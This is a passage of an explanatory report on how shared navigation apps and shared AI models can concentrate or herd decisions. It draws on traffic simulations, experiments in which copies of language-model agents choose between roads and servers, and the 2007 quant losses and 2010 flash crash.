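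Giving drivers more information might also stop them from crowding onto the same roads in some cases. Li, Saad and Lokhov (2020), in *Reducing Urban Traffic Congestion Due To Localized Routing Decisions*, simulated drivers who could see congestion only on the roads leaving the next junction. When they added shortcuts from populous areas to the edge of the city centre, most of the shortcuts made traffic worse by attracting too many cars. The researchers suggested that drivers who knew about conditions further away might learn over repeated trips to avoid the crowded shortcuts.

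### Diversion onto local streets

People first complained that navigation apps spread traffic out. Before smartphones, most drivers kept to freeways and main roads because they knew few alternatives. In an article summarised by Planetizen (2018), the journalist Alexis Madrigal argued that apps had removed this limit on drivers' selfishness and spread congestion across the street grid.

Keimer, Laurent-Brouty and colleagues (2017), in *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management*, simulated 27,500 vehicles an hour on the I-210 freeway through Pasadena, near Los Angeles, and two main streets parallel to it. Without apps, most drivers stayed on the freeway even though the streets were faster. As adoption rose, more drivers left the freeway, until at about 17 percent adoption all three routes took equally long, a condition called user equilibrium. But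 some of the traffic was then on streets with traffic lights and stop signs, which handle heavy flows badly. Keimer and colleagues noted that competing routing services did not cooperate, and that companies such as Uber and Lyft relied heavily on these services.

Another simulation, by Jérôme Thai, Nicolas Laurent-Brouty and Alexandre Bayen, covered the Los Angeles road network. In a passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018), they reported that total distance driven fell as more drivers followed apps, but that the share of drivers who spent 10 to 20 minutes on low-capacity roads rose sharply. Such roads normally carry so few cars that a small diversion greatly increases their traffic. Some towns tried to keep this traffic out. In January 2018, Leonia, a New Jersey town beside the approach to the George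 Washington Bridge, closed dozens of its side streets to non-residents at rush hour.

Residents bear most of the harm in these cases, which is different from the herding that shared models are said to cause. Drivers in Pasadena were already crowding onto one road before they had apps, and the apps moved some of them to other roads.

### Similar routes from rival apps

More recent work has found the opposite movement, from many small roads onto a few large ones. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, simulated individual vehicles during the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They estimated trips from the GPS records of private cars and requested a route for each trip from six services: Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox, and TomTom's fastest, shortest and fuel-saving options. They raised the share of drivers using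 one service from 0 to 100 percent in ten-point steps. At each step they chose the app users at random and ran the simulation ten times.

For the same trip, routes from different services overlapped by 76.4 percent on average, with a range of 68 to 97 percent. Some of this overlap occurs because there are a limited number of sensible routes between two places. The services' routes overlapped by only 57.2 percent on average with the simulator's own fastest routes, which it calculated from different criteria. Three of the six options belong to TomTom, so the 76.4 percent average may overstate the similarity between rival companies.

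Cornacchia and colleagues measured route diversity as the number of road segments that at least one vehicle used. It rose by about 1 percent at most at low adoption, and then fell. The table shows the range across services.

| | Florence | Milan | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in route diversity at full adoption, heavy traffic | 11.8–14.3% | 3.8–6.9% | 9.7–14.3% |
| Change in CO₂ at full adoption, light traffic | −2.2 to −5.0% | −6.6 to −11.1% | −3.7 to +2.4% |
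| Adoption share with the lowest CO₂, heavy traffic | 70–80% | 60–100% | 20–70% |
| Share of CO₂ emitted on highways and main roads, from no adoption to full | 18% to 36% | 10% to 26% | 26% to 34% |

In light traffic, the apps usually cut emissions, and the cuts grew as more drivers used them. In heavy traffic, the gains grew at first but shrank or reversed past a threshold that depended on the city and the service. The gains were largest in Milan, where Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19 to 22 percent at full adoption, while the gains from Mapbox and Bing Maps peaked at about 12 percent. In Rome, emissions were lowest with 20 percent of drivers on Bing Maps or 40 percent on Google Maps. Beyond their thresholds, Bing Maps raised emissions by 9.1 percent compared with no app use, Mapbox by 4.6 percent and Google Maps by 2.2 percent. TomTom's fuel-saving option followed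 the same pattern, because a route that saves fuel for one car stops saving it when many cars crowd onto it.

In Florence, the services sent drivers to a main road with spare capacity, and the gains levelled off as the road filled, whereas in Rome they sent drivers to roads that were already crowded.

Cornacchia and colleagues also simulated a square grid of identical roads. When every car had the same origin and destination, route diversity and emissions both fell as adoption rose. Emissions stopped falling only when the researchers added a second stream of traffic that crossed the first, so that the fastest routes met at the centre and cars got in each other's way.

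Cornacchia and colleagues briefly report that letting drivers choose among different navigation services gave results similar to putting all app users on one. They attribute this to competing services pursuing similar goals and so giving similar advice. A mix of apps would then bring little of the benefit of diversity, and the same would be true of a mix of time-series foundation models.

Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates to keep accidents and roadworks out of the simulation, so the services relied on typical traffic instead of live conditions. The simulation therefore can't show how live feedback between apps and drivers would change the results. A real app would detect a main road filling up and might send later drivers elsewhere, reducing the concentration. Cornacchia and colleagues expected feedback to make the concentration worse and called their results a probable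 underestimate.

The simulated drivers without apps each took the fastest route after the simulator had multiplied the expected time on every road by a random number between 1 and 5. This scatters them over many small streets, so full adoption of any app must look like concentration by comparison. The results held when the upper limit was 3 or 7, but random scatter still differs from the assumption Keimer and colleagues made, that drivers without apps stay on the freeway. This difference probably explains much of why one group found that apps move cars onto small streets and the other found the opposite. The effect of an app on concentration depends on what its users would otherwise have done, which neither study measured directly.

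### A queue that settles and stays

Shared route advice can also do lasting harm without making traffic swing between roads. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) models two roads with a common entrance. The short road can carry 900 cars an hour and the longer one 1,800. In the main example, 2,100 cars arrive each hour, which the two roads could handle together. Without an app, a third of the drivers take the short road. App users take whichever road is faster at that moment.

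The short road reaches capacity once about 15 percent of drivers use the app. Under the model's formulas, the short road then takes about 7 minutes and the longer road nearly 10, so the app keeps recommending the short road even as drivers queue at its entrance. If everyone uses the app and always follows it, about 1,285 cars an hour head for the short road, but only 900 can enter. The queue grows by 385 cars an hour while the longer road runs at less than half its capacity.

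Toso and colleagues proved that traffic on the two roads always settles at this pattern, wherever it starts. App users in their model respond immediately to current conditions, without the delay that caused swings in the queueing models. A traffic authority that looked only for oscillation would see steady, unjammed traffic on both roads and miss the cars at the entrance.

When Toso and colleagues assumed that drivers paid little attention to differences in travel time, the queue appeared only once nearly all of them used the app. With 1,500 cars an hour instead of 2,100, no queue formed, and if drivers followed the advice, the average trip was shortest when about 28 percent of them used the app.

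The result also depends on what the app measures. The model's travel times cover the two roads but not the wait to enter them. An app that included the wait for the short road would start to favour the longer one as the queue grew. Toso and colleagues tested the model in 15-minute runs of a simulator that tracks individual vehicles. When the share of drivers using the app passed a certain level, fewer cars got through and the access road filled up, as the model predicted, but the queue levelled off instead of growing without limit.

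### What the apps save

The best-known estimate in the apps' favour comes from Google researchers. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) simulated Salt Lake City on a day in December 2020, with 82,500 to 137,000 trips an hour. In one version, all drivers followed routes that location records showed they or others had taken. In the other, a random group of drivers, equal in size to the city's share of Google Maps users, took the route that was fastest when they left. On average, this group saved 6.5 percent of their travel time and 1.7 percent of their CO₂ emissions. Those whose route changed saved 12.5 percent of their time.

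Some drivers in the comparison version probably already used apps, which would make the estimate too low. But Arora and colleagues reported savings only for the drivers who received advice, and did not report whether other drivers became slower. The pandemic had also reduced traffic, and Cornacchia and colleagues found that apps help most reliably when traffic is light. Arora and colleagues expected larger savings when congestion returned, which is plausible at the adoption share they simulated, but the results from Rome suggest it would not hold at every share.

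*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports a field experiment in ten large US cities. Google chose about 100 congested road segments in each city. For six months, Google Maps switched from day to day between its usual routing and a version that steered drivers away from those segments when another route took a similar time. This changed the advice for fewer than 2 percent of trips. Speeds on the chosen segments rose by a median of about 2 percent. Across all the segments that gained or lost traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35 percent, and by 0.5 percent in the morning and afternoon peaks. In Atlanta, the change moved cars from the central highway to a larger number of roads around the edge of the city.

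The experiment compared two kinds of Google routing, so it doesn't show what the app saves compared with having no app. It does show that the app's usual advice had left some traffic more concentrated than it needed to be, and this is the best direct evidence that the effect exists outside simulations. The gains were small, but the experiment changed few trips. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) found in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* that New York's toll for entering central Manhattan raised speeds there by 11 percent and also sped up roads outside the toll area, because on busy roads a small drop in traffic makes a large difference to speed. This could explain why so few trips mattered, and a small amount of extra crowding should slow traffic considerably for the same reason.

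Arora and Kreidieh wrote that no leading navigation product yet optimises routes for the whole system. Coordinated fleets and public traffic management could also do some of this optimisation.

### Concentration without proof of oscillation

None of these studies observed apps making traffic swing back and forth between routes, but their designs were unlikely to reveal it. Cornacchia and colleagues fixed each route in advance from typical conditions. Arora, Li and colleagues updated traffic every ten minutes, which could have produced herding among drivers who left in the same interval, but they reported only hourly averages. The field experiment compared whole days. To detect an oscillation, researchers would need traffic counts on competing roads every few minutes and records of the apps' recommendations, which the companies hold.

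Traffic swings would also be smaller if fewer drivers used the same app. Suppose 1,000 cars an hour choose between two identical roads, and drivers without an app split evenly. If 40 percent use an app that sends them all to whichever road was faster in the last report, traffic could alternate between 700 cars on one road and 300 on the other. With 10 percent, it would alternate between 550 and 450. Drivers also set out at different times and see reports of different ages, which would reduce the swings further. Where one road is nearly always faster, as in the example of the short road and the ring road, the advice rarely changes, so traffic stays concentrated on that road.

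Forecasts should reduce the risk of oscillation further. According to *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic* (Wang, 2026), the app predicts traffic by combining live data from its users with historical data. The historical data include traffic that the app's earlier advice helped to create, so on an ordinary day the forecast can account for drivers' reactions to the app without modelling them. Historical data are much less useful after a freeway crash, because drivers' reactions depend on where the crash is and how many of them receive the same detour. If apps do cause oscillation, the hour after an accident is probably the best time to look for it.

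Forecasts do much less to reduce concentration, as Kaysi's distinction between the two problems implies. The services in the Italian simulations already routed drivers by expected traffic, and the routes still converged. A perfect forecast of each driver's travel time leads only to the user equilibrium. In the first example, it would correctly predict 30 minutes on both roads, and no driver would have a reason to switch.

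## Experiments with AI agents that compete for the same road or server

Records of real traffic can't isolate the effect of a shared model, because nobody can rerun the same morning with a different model behind each driver's app. Researchers can get closer to isolating it with AI agents, programs in which a language model makes choices for someone. They have copies of one model choose between simulated roads or servers, change a sentence in the text the copies read, and run the same days again. The results bear directly on the first two premises of the argument, that shared models correlate decisions and that correlated decisions don't cancel out.

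Ballestero and colleagues asked people and 16 language models to name, for example, a city, with an incentive either to match another player of the same kind or to differ from them. When the incentive was to match, copies of one model gave the same answer 72 percent of the time and people 31 percent. When it was to differ, people matched only 4 percent of the time, but copies still matched 27 percent of the time, even though the models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure. Pairing two different models lowered the agreement rate, though it stayed above the human one. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies that knew they faced a copy of themselves. In games that reward different choices, several open-weight models, which anyone can download, still did worse than players who randomise optimally.

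Those players met once, but commuters use the same roads every day, so a copy that ends up in a jam has a chance to learn from it.

### Fifty copies on two roads

Ezaki and colleagues tested whether 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini would learn from experience to spread out across two identical roads over 60 days of commuting. Each road takes 20 minutes when empty and 100 when everyone uses it, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. Each morning, every agent read the rules, its own road and travel time for each of the last five days, and a traffic message. The instructions asked it to consider how other drivers might react. Ezaki and colleagues compared four traffic messages and ran the experiment ten times with each.

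| Morning message | Average trip | Share of agents taking the road that was quieter yesterday | What the crowd did |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 min | 96% | Nearly everyone changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 min | 69% | Swung back and forth, less and less widely |
| A tip naming the quieter road | 64 min | 54% | Stayed near an even split |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 min | 4% | Nearly everyone stayed on one road |

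Fifty drivers who each flipped a coin would average 60.8 minutes, so the agents did worse than coins under every message.

With no message, the agents shared only a way of reacting to their own trips. In one run, 29 drivers took the slower road on the second day and 21 took the other. All 29 then switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, which put 48 drivers on the same road. The road that the 29 left went from 4 cars above balance to 23 below, a correction of 27 for a gap of 4. That is a response strength of almost 7, above the limit of 2 that the earlier equation gives without delay. The swings stopped growing only because there were no more drivers to move.

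The warning produced the opposite failure, in which agents avoided the quieter road because they expected others to flock to it. That road was therefore still quieter the next morning, when the agents got the same message and stayed away again. With 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, a driver in the jam takes 95 minutes and could take 26 by switching alone, but hardly any switched. Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten runs to day 100, and no crowd broke up. In smaller groups of 20, agents changed roads after 3 percent of slow trips, and the few that reached the empty road typically went back to the jam the next day. In one run, agents mentioned other drivers switching or crowding in 89 percent of the reasons they gave.

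### Splitting the lost time into bias and variation

The frozen crowd and the swinging crowd lost almost the same amount of time. The cost of a trip shows why. If a share *p* of the drivers uses one road, the average trip that day takes

60 + 160(*p* − ½)² minutes

Now let *f* be the share that takes whichever road was quieter the day before. Since *f* is always either *p* or 1 − *p*, it can replace *p* in the formula. An average of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so over many days

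average trip = 60 + 160[(average *f* − ½)² + variance of *f*]

The squared term is the loss from a lasting bias towards or away from yesterday's quieter road, and the variance term is the loss from day-to-day changes in the crowd's response.

With no message, the bias accounted for 34.1 of the 34.2 minutes above 60. With the warning, the bias again added about 34 minutes, and variation added very little. Agents with no message rushed to the road that had been quiet the day before, and agents with the warning avoided it, but both groups were 46 percentage points away from an even split. When agents read the previous day's travel times, bias added about 6 minutes and variation about 5. With the tip alone, bias added 0.4 minutes and variation 4.

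The split also connects these results to the forecasting errors that don't average out. When drivers flip coins independently, the variance of *f* is 0.25/*N*, which adds 0.8 minutes with 50 drivers and would add 0.08 with 500. A bias that all the copies share adds 34 minutes regardless of the number of drivers.

Ezaki and colleagues also simulated simple learning programs, which favour the road with the lower estimated travel time but choose with some randomness. These programs stayed near an even split without a message and oscillated when they were shown yesterday's travel times, whereas the same information reduced swings among the GPT agents.

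### Warning only some of the drivers

About 70 percent of agents who read the travel-time report took yesterday's quieter road, which was too many, while only about 4 percent of those who read the warning did, which was far too few. If agents kept responding this way, showing the warning to 30 percent of them and the travel times to the rest would split them evenly between the roads.

As the calculation predicted, trips were shortest when only some agents received the warning. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes when no agents received it, 65 when 5 did, 69 when 10 did, 80 when 15 did and 95 when all 20 did. Groups of 50 did best with 12 warned agents. The gain was smaller than predicted because the crowd still varied more from day to day than it would have if the agents had chosen independently. A forecaster that sent shippers different messages would need to know how strongly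 their model reacts to each one, because the right proportion for GPT-5.4 mini would be wrong for a model that reacts differently.

When Ezaki and colleagues added yesterday's travel times to the bare tip, the average trip lengthened from 64 to 80 minutes and traffic oscillated in all five runs. Adding the times to the warning shortened the average trip from 95 to 86 minutes, but only 13 percent of agents took the quieter road, although they had been told how much faster it was the day before.

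When the travel times replaced the warning on day 31, at least 96 percent of the agents took the quiet road that morning, so the jam moved there. The swings then shrank, and the average trip fell to between 67 and 74 minutes.

### Other models, and models that reason

The full freeze did not appear in every model. Ezaki and colleagues ran the tip and the warning with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. In both, the warning further reduced the share of agents taking the quieter road, from about a quarter to 13 percent. But it added only about 3 minutes to the average trip for Claude and 5 for Gemini, because day-to-day variation fell as the bias against that road grew.

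Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before it answered also helped. With the warning, trips averaged 70 minutes at low reasoning effort and 75 at medium, compared with 91.5 without reasoning. The newer GPT-6 Luna, however, did worse when it reasoned. At its default setting, which includes reasoning, its agents got stuck on one road in all ten runs, five of them with the tip alone. Trips took 92 minutes with the tip and 90 with the warning. When every copy of a model reasons about how others will react but stops after one step, all the copies reach the same conclusion.

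Every version of the instructions asked the agents to consider how other drivers would react, which may have encouraged this second-guessing. The wording of the warning also mattered. One paraphrase froze the crowd as the original did, while another produced a partial jam with 83-minute trips.

### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues then recruited 240 people to play in twelve groups of 20 for 40 days, with a bonus for shorter trips. Six groups saw the previous day's travel times and averaged 62.0 minutes per trip. The other six saw the tip with the warning and averaged 61.8. Twenty people choosing by coin flip would have averaged 62.0. Groups of 20 GPT agents took 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 with the warning. The comparison is loose because the people and the agents played at different times and only the people earned money, but the gap under the warning is very large.

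Many people had a steady habit of taking the quieter road or of avoiding it, rather than choosing at random each day. A person's habit in the first half of the game predicted the second half well, with correlations of 0.73 in the travel-time condition and 0.81 in the warning condition. This mix of opposing habits, which resembled a polyculture, roughly cancelled out, and on an average day 51 percent of people took the quieter road. The GPT agents that read the warning were close to a pure monoculture, with 98 of 100 taking the quieter road on fewer than a tenth of days, compared with only 11 of 120 people.

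Another 240 people shared roads with GPT agents, in 24 groups that all saw the warning. They knew that some of the players were AI, but not how many.

| GPT agents among 20 drivers | Average trip, all drivers | Average trip, people | Average trip, agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 min | 61.3 min | 61.2 min |
| 10 | 61.9 min | 57.2 min | 66.5 min |
| 15 | 71.0 min | 43.5 min | 80.2 min |
| 20 | about 96 min | – | about 96 min |

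The agents kept avoiding the quieter road, and people learned to take it. With 15 agents and five people, the people took it 91 percent of the time overall and 95 percent by the last ten days. But five people were too few to even out the traffic. With all five on the quieter road and all 15 agents on the other, trips would take 40 and 80 minutes and average 70, which is close to what happened.

*Games with Rational and Herding Players* (2026) gives a theoretical version of the same limit. On two similar routes, drivers who respond sensibly can fully offset a herd that makes up no more than half of the traffic, but a larger herd makes the network less efficient. By this account, the average trip time is a poor measure of herding when less than half of drivers use a shared model. Trip times can still differ between agents and people, though. With 10 agents in the group, the average trip was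 close to 62 minutes, and the agents' trips took 9 minutes longer than the people's. No agent in any mixed group averaged less than 60 minutes over the game, while 129 of the 240 people did.

Companies that delegate to a shared model could therefore be harmed by its herding while their rivals benefit. That gives them a reason to stop using the model, as in Mitzenmacher's simulations, and they can do so without knowing how many others use it. People in the mixed groups guessed that AI controlled between 63 and 69 percent of the players, whether the true figure was 25, 50 or 75 percent. They still adapted, because the empty road stayed fast.

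### A better model that too many rivals use

Firms may stay with a shared model because it is better than the alternatives. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) studies how long such an advantage lasts. In its game, 11 agents repeatedly choose one of two sides. Those on the side with fewer players gain a point, and the rest lose one. Some agents run Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the others run the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

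Suppose the weaker agents lean slightly towards one side, choosing it with probability ½ + ε, and the stronger model spots the lean and picks the other side with probability *q*. A few strong agents profit from this. As their share *f* grows, their own votes begin to fill the side they are aiming for. The lean of the weak agents, 2ε(1 − *f*), and the opposite push of the strong ones, (2*q* − 1)*f*, balance when

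*f* = 2ε/(2ε + 2*q* − 1)

Chong and colleagues estimated ε at 0.039 and *q* at 0.737, which puts the turning point at 14 percent. Above that share, the strong agents are usually in the majority and lose. When the other agents are hard to predict, there is little to exploit, so a small group of good forecasters uses it up.

In the games, a lone Pro agent did slightly better than its weaker rivals, losing 0.13 points a round while they lost 0.25. With two or three Pro agents, the advantage was gone. With six, the Pro agents lost 0.46 a round and the weaker agents 0.13. These figures come from one to three games per setting, and the lone agent's advantage is within the noise. The reversal with six is clearer but is weaker evidence about skill, because any six of the 11 agents would form the majority whenever they followed a shared habit.

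The game is more like choosing a detour than forecasting sales. A model that finds an overlooked port is useful only while few shippers act on it, whereas a model that better predicts a retailer's own customers stays useful to that retailer however many others use it.

### Nine jobs and room for eight

Computing services face a version of the port problem, and AI agents already submit jobs to them. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and let them choose between two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. When a server received more requests than it could process, a lottery decided which succeeded, and the rest could try again until a deadline four rounds after the start.

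In one version, every agent running GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups, sixteen agents chose A and six succeeded. The other ten saw that B had been idle and all moved there, leaving A empty, and two succeeded. The remaining eight went back to A. When the researchers hid the counts, most rejected agents tried A again and the jobs finished sooner, though every job met its deadline in both versions.

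Hiding shared information can also make things worse. In another version, server A was out of service for two rounds, and the official status report, always two rounds old, still listed it as dead after it had recovered. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents missed 74 percent of their deadlines when they could not see the request counts and 20 percent when they could. The counts helped because a successful request at A showed every agent that the server was working again.

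Ezaki and colleagues then tested what agents do right after such a discovery. Nine jobs remained with one round to go, and the servers had room for six at A and two at B. Every agent saw a record of a success at A. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all of their requests to A, so they completed about six jobs and left B idle. If the other eight agents chose A, the ninth would succeed two times in three at A and would be certain to succeed at B. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent most of its requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 jobs. Telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents were competing did not remove the crowding.

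The shared record was correct and raised Sol's completed jobs from 2.1 to 6.0. Some capacity still went unused because of how the agents were allocated among the servers. Agents with identical input all have the same probability of choosing a given server. Nine such agents do best when each picks A 74 percent of the time, which completes 7.4 jobs on average. None of the five models reached that average.

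Ezaki and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of correlation by adding a random number to each prompt, with no instruction about what to do with it. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. The full set of prompts was identical in both cases, so only the grouping changed. Sol sent 160 of its 216 requests to A when the numbers matched and 158 when they differed, but its groups completed an average of 5.1 jobs with matching numbers and 7.3 with different ones. Gemini's average rose from 5.5 to 7.3. The agents with different numbers were no better informed and chose A about as often. They did better because their choices no longer moved together. Haiku ignored the numbers and chose A every time, so the effect depends on the model.

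Crowding also costs nothing if there is room or time to absorb it. Let *n* be the number of jobs left, *a* and *b* the capacities of the two servers, and *h* the number of rounds remaining. If everyone always chooses A, the group loses

min(*n*, *h*(*a* + *b*)) − min(*n*, *ha*)

jobs that it could have completed. With nine jobs, capacities of six and two, and one round, that is 8 − 6 = 2. With six jobs, or with two rounds, it is zero. Haiku's results matched the formula in every group, and Luna's losses also disappeared in both of the easier settings.

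### Whether different models cope better with scarcity

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource with room for *C* of them. Most of the groups ran on small, old language models such as GPT-2. Each model read the recent demand figures and predicted the next one, and software turned the prediction into a probability of using the resource. Johnson concluded that when fewer than about half of the agents fit, using different models and letting them learn from experience increases overload, while with more room the same two changes bring overload close to zero. By this reasoning, a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should run "identical cheap firmware" in all the cars.

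Johnson lists the best performer under scarcity as a population of identical models, but according to the description of the method, each agent decided by an independent coin flip, using the resource with probability *C*/7. These agents read no forecast, so they could not share a forecasting error, and their probability was already set using the correct capacity, *C*. With two places, seven such agents overload the resource about 32 percent of the time.

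When places were scarce, independent randomisation tuned to the capacity beat language models. This result doesn't support installing the same forecasting model in every car in a city, because firms that take the same forecast from the same model do not randomise independently. The closest match to those firms among Johnson's populations is the one with identical models that adapted to experience. It had the worst overload of all when places were scarce, because up to seven agents herded together. Populations that mixed models and also learned did better than that one, both when places were scarce and when they were plentiful.

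Counting overloads is also a crude way to compare populations. If seven agents all followed one shared coin that came up "go" two times in seven, they would overload a resource with room for two in only 29 percent of rounds, slightly less often than the independent agents. But all seven would go in each of those rounds, and the resource would be empty in the rest.

Mori and Johnson had earlier compared coin-flippers with larger commercial models. With four agents and room for two, coin-flippers would overload the resource in 31 percent of rounds. Small models did so in 54 percent and larger ones, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 73 percent. The runs also differed in other ways, such as the personalities assigned in the instructions, so model size may not be the cause. With three agents and room for one, agents instructed to be cautious overloaded the resource 25 percent of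 the time, and agents instructed to be optimistic did so 89 percent of the time. The optimists' choices were nearly uncorrelated from round to round. They crowded the resource because each of them asked for a place almost every time, which is the effect described by the bias term. Day-to-day correlation can therefore be low in a group whose members all lean the same way.

### How far small games speak for firms

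The size of these effects depends on details that a firm may not think of as decisions, such as the format of the information its agents read. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 agents on a circle and had each one repeatedly move forward, stay or move back after reading where the others were. GPT-5.4 mini agents gathered at one point in all 12 runs when they read the positions as a few summary numbers, and in none when they read a histogram of the same positions. Claude agents did the reverse at the stronger of two settings. The agents had no goal, so gathering was neither a success nor a failure, but the finding gives reason to doubt that a figure such as 95 minutes would hold for another message or model. A software company that rewrites the text its routing assistant reads may also change how all its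 customers respond on the same day.

The games probably exaggerate herding in several ways. The two roads were identical and so were the drivers' needs, whereas ten shippers have different cargo, contracts and deadlines. Many firms also route goods with software that calculates travel times, and that software may not try to predict what other users will do, as a language model does when asked. The agents also had no supervisor. A logistics manager whose cargo queued for a month while a nearby port stood empty would probably override the tool, and people in the mixed groups did something similar when they took the road the agents avoided.

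That protection depends on agents facing the same choice repeatedly. Ports close only occasionally, and a shipper that diverts cargo after a storm may decide once, within hours, and without any record of how the other nine responded to the last storm. This is closer to the final round of the two-server experiment, where agents had a single choice, correct information and nothing to learn from afterwards. Software agents that submit jobs to cloud services face almost the same choice as the agents in that experiment.

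The road experiments also leave out the comparison that matters most here, since Ezaki and colleagues never put different models on the same roads under the same message. A rough estimate from their figures assumes that half of the drivers use GPT-5.4 mini, half use Claude Haiku 4.5, and each model responds to the warning as it did when tested alone. About 8.5 percent of drivers would then take the quieter road, and the average trip would take at least 88 minutes, compared with 95 for GPT alone. This mix would still do poorly because both models tend to avoid the quieter road. The people did well because many of them favored one road and many favored the other.

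## Flash crashes and crowded trades in financial markets

Firms that trade shares handed decisions to software long before shippers did, and exchanges record the time and price of every trade, so financial markets offer detailed evidence of what happened when many automated traders acted alike. The two episodes most relevant to shared models are the losses of computer-driven hedge funds in August 2007 and the collapse and recovery of US share prices on the afternoon of 6 May 2010.

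### How one sale causes the next

Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money, borrows $400 million and holds $500 million of shares. If prices fall by 2 percent, the fund loses $10 million and has $90 million of its own money left. If its lenders let it borrow only four times its own money, it must sell about 8 percent of its shares to cut its holdings from $490 million to $450 million.

If ten such funds hold the same shares, they all sell at once and lower the price again. How far it falls depends on liquidity, the readiness of other traders to buy without a large discount. If selling 1 percent of the group's holdings lowers the price by 0.1 percent, the first round of sales takes off another 0.8 percent, the second takes off 0.32 percent, and the total fall is about 3.3 percent. If buyers grow nervous and the same sale lowers the price by 0.2 percent, the total fall is about 10 percent.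 At 0.25 percent, each round is as large as the one before, and the fall continues until someone outside the group intervenes.

Funds that sell because the price fell push it further down, even when their information is current. At the port, by contrast, shippers who see that it is full send less, which shrinks the surplus, and they overshoot only because their information is old. The ten funds also have to hold the same shares, because otherwise one fund's forced sale would cost the other nine nothing.

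### The quant losses of August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds reported record losses. A Highbridge fund was down 18 percent for the month by 8 August, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 percent in a week. Most of the losses were at "market-neutral" funds, which use statistical models to buy shares they expect to do well and sell borrowed shares they expect to do badly, so that market-wide movements roughly cancel out.

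Khandani and Lo (2007) proposed in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* that one or more large portfolios of this kind had to be sold quickly, possibly after a lender demanded more collateral. The sales moved prices against every fund with a similar portfolio. Those funds lost money, cut their positions and moved prices further, as in the ten-fund example. On 10 August the strategies rebounded sharply, which fits forced selling better than it fits bad news about the companies.

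Khandani and Lo (2008) looked for traces of this in a follow-up paper with the same title. They couldn't see the funds' positions, so they simulated portfolios built on five well-known ways of ranking shares. In July, portfolios that favoured shares that were cheap relative to book value, earnings or cash flow steadily lost value, while those that favoured shares with rising prices or earnings made money. They took this as a sign that somebody was already selling off a large portfolio. In trading records at five-minute intervals, they found signs of a short burst of selling on the morning of 1 August and a longer one from the opening on 6 August until 1 p.m.

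The records also suggest that liquidity fell. Khandani and Lo simulated a simple form of market-making, which means buying from hurried sellers and selling to hurried buyers. The simulated strategy made money before and after that week but lost money during it, though traders who could hold their positions for longer did better. Khandani and Lo concluded that from 8 August market-makers had put less money at risk.

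Shared software was probably not the cause. In their 2007 abstract, Khandani and Lo called the quantitative nature of the strategies "incidental" and blamed the hurried sale of similar portfolios. The five rankings came from academic research that any fund could read, so rivals could end up with similar holdings without sharing a supplier. Those shared ideas made the funds vulnerable to one another's selling, and borrowing and the thin market turned that vulnerability into losses.

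The funds also ignored one another, as the fourth premise of the argument about shared models requires. Their risk models were calibrated on past prices. Khandani and Lo quote an analyst, Rothman, who wrote that those models had not allowed for quantitative managers "creating our own contagion". All of this rests on simulated portfolios, and Khandani and Lo described their hypotheses as speculative and asked readers to be sceptical.

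### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

The 2010 crash left better evidence, because investigators could see which account made each trade. According to the joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, at 2:32 p.m. on an already nervous day. The sale, worth about $4.1 billion, was meant to protect the company against a fall in shares it already owned. Its program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

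According to the regulators' summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the same trader had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts. This time it took 20 minutes, because the program set its pace by trading volume alone, which was misleading. If fast traders pass 100 contracts among themselves ten times, volume rises by 1,000 and the program sells 90 more contracts, although nobody new has bought any. Something like this happened just before the low point. The regulators' report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, describes 14 seconds in which high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their holdings.

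By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. An automatic safeguard then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices steadied and began to recover. But many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from the securities' 2:40 prices. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop.

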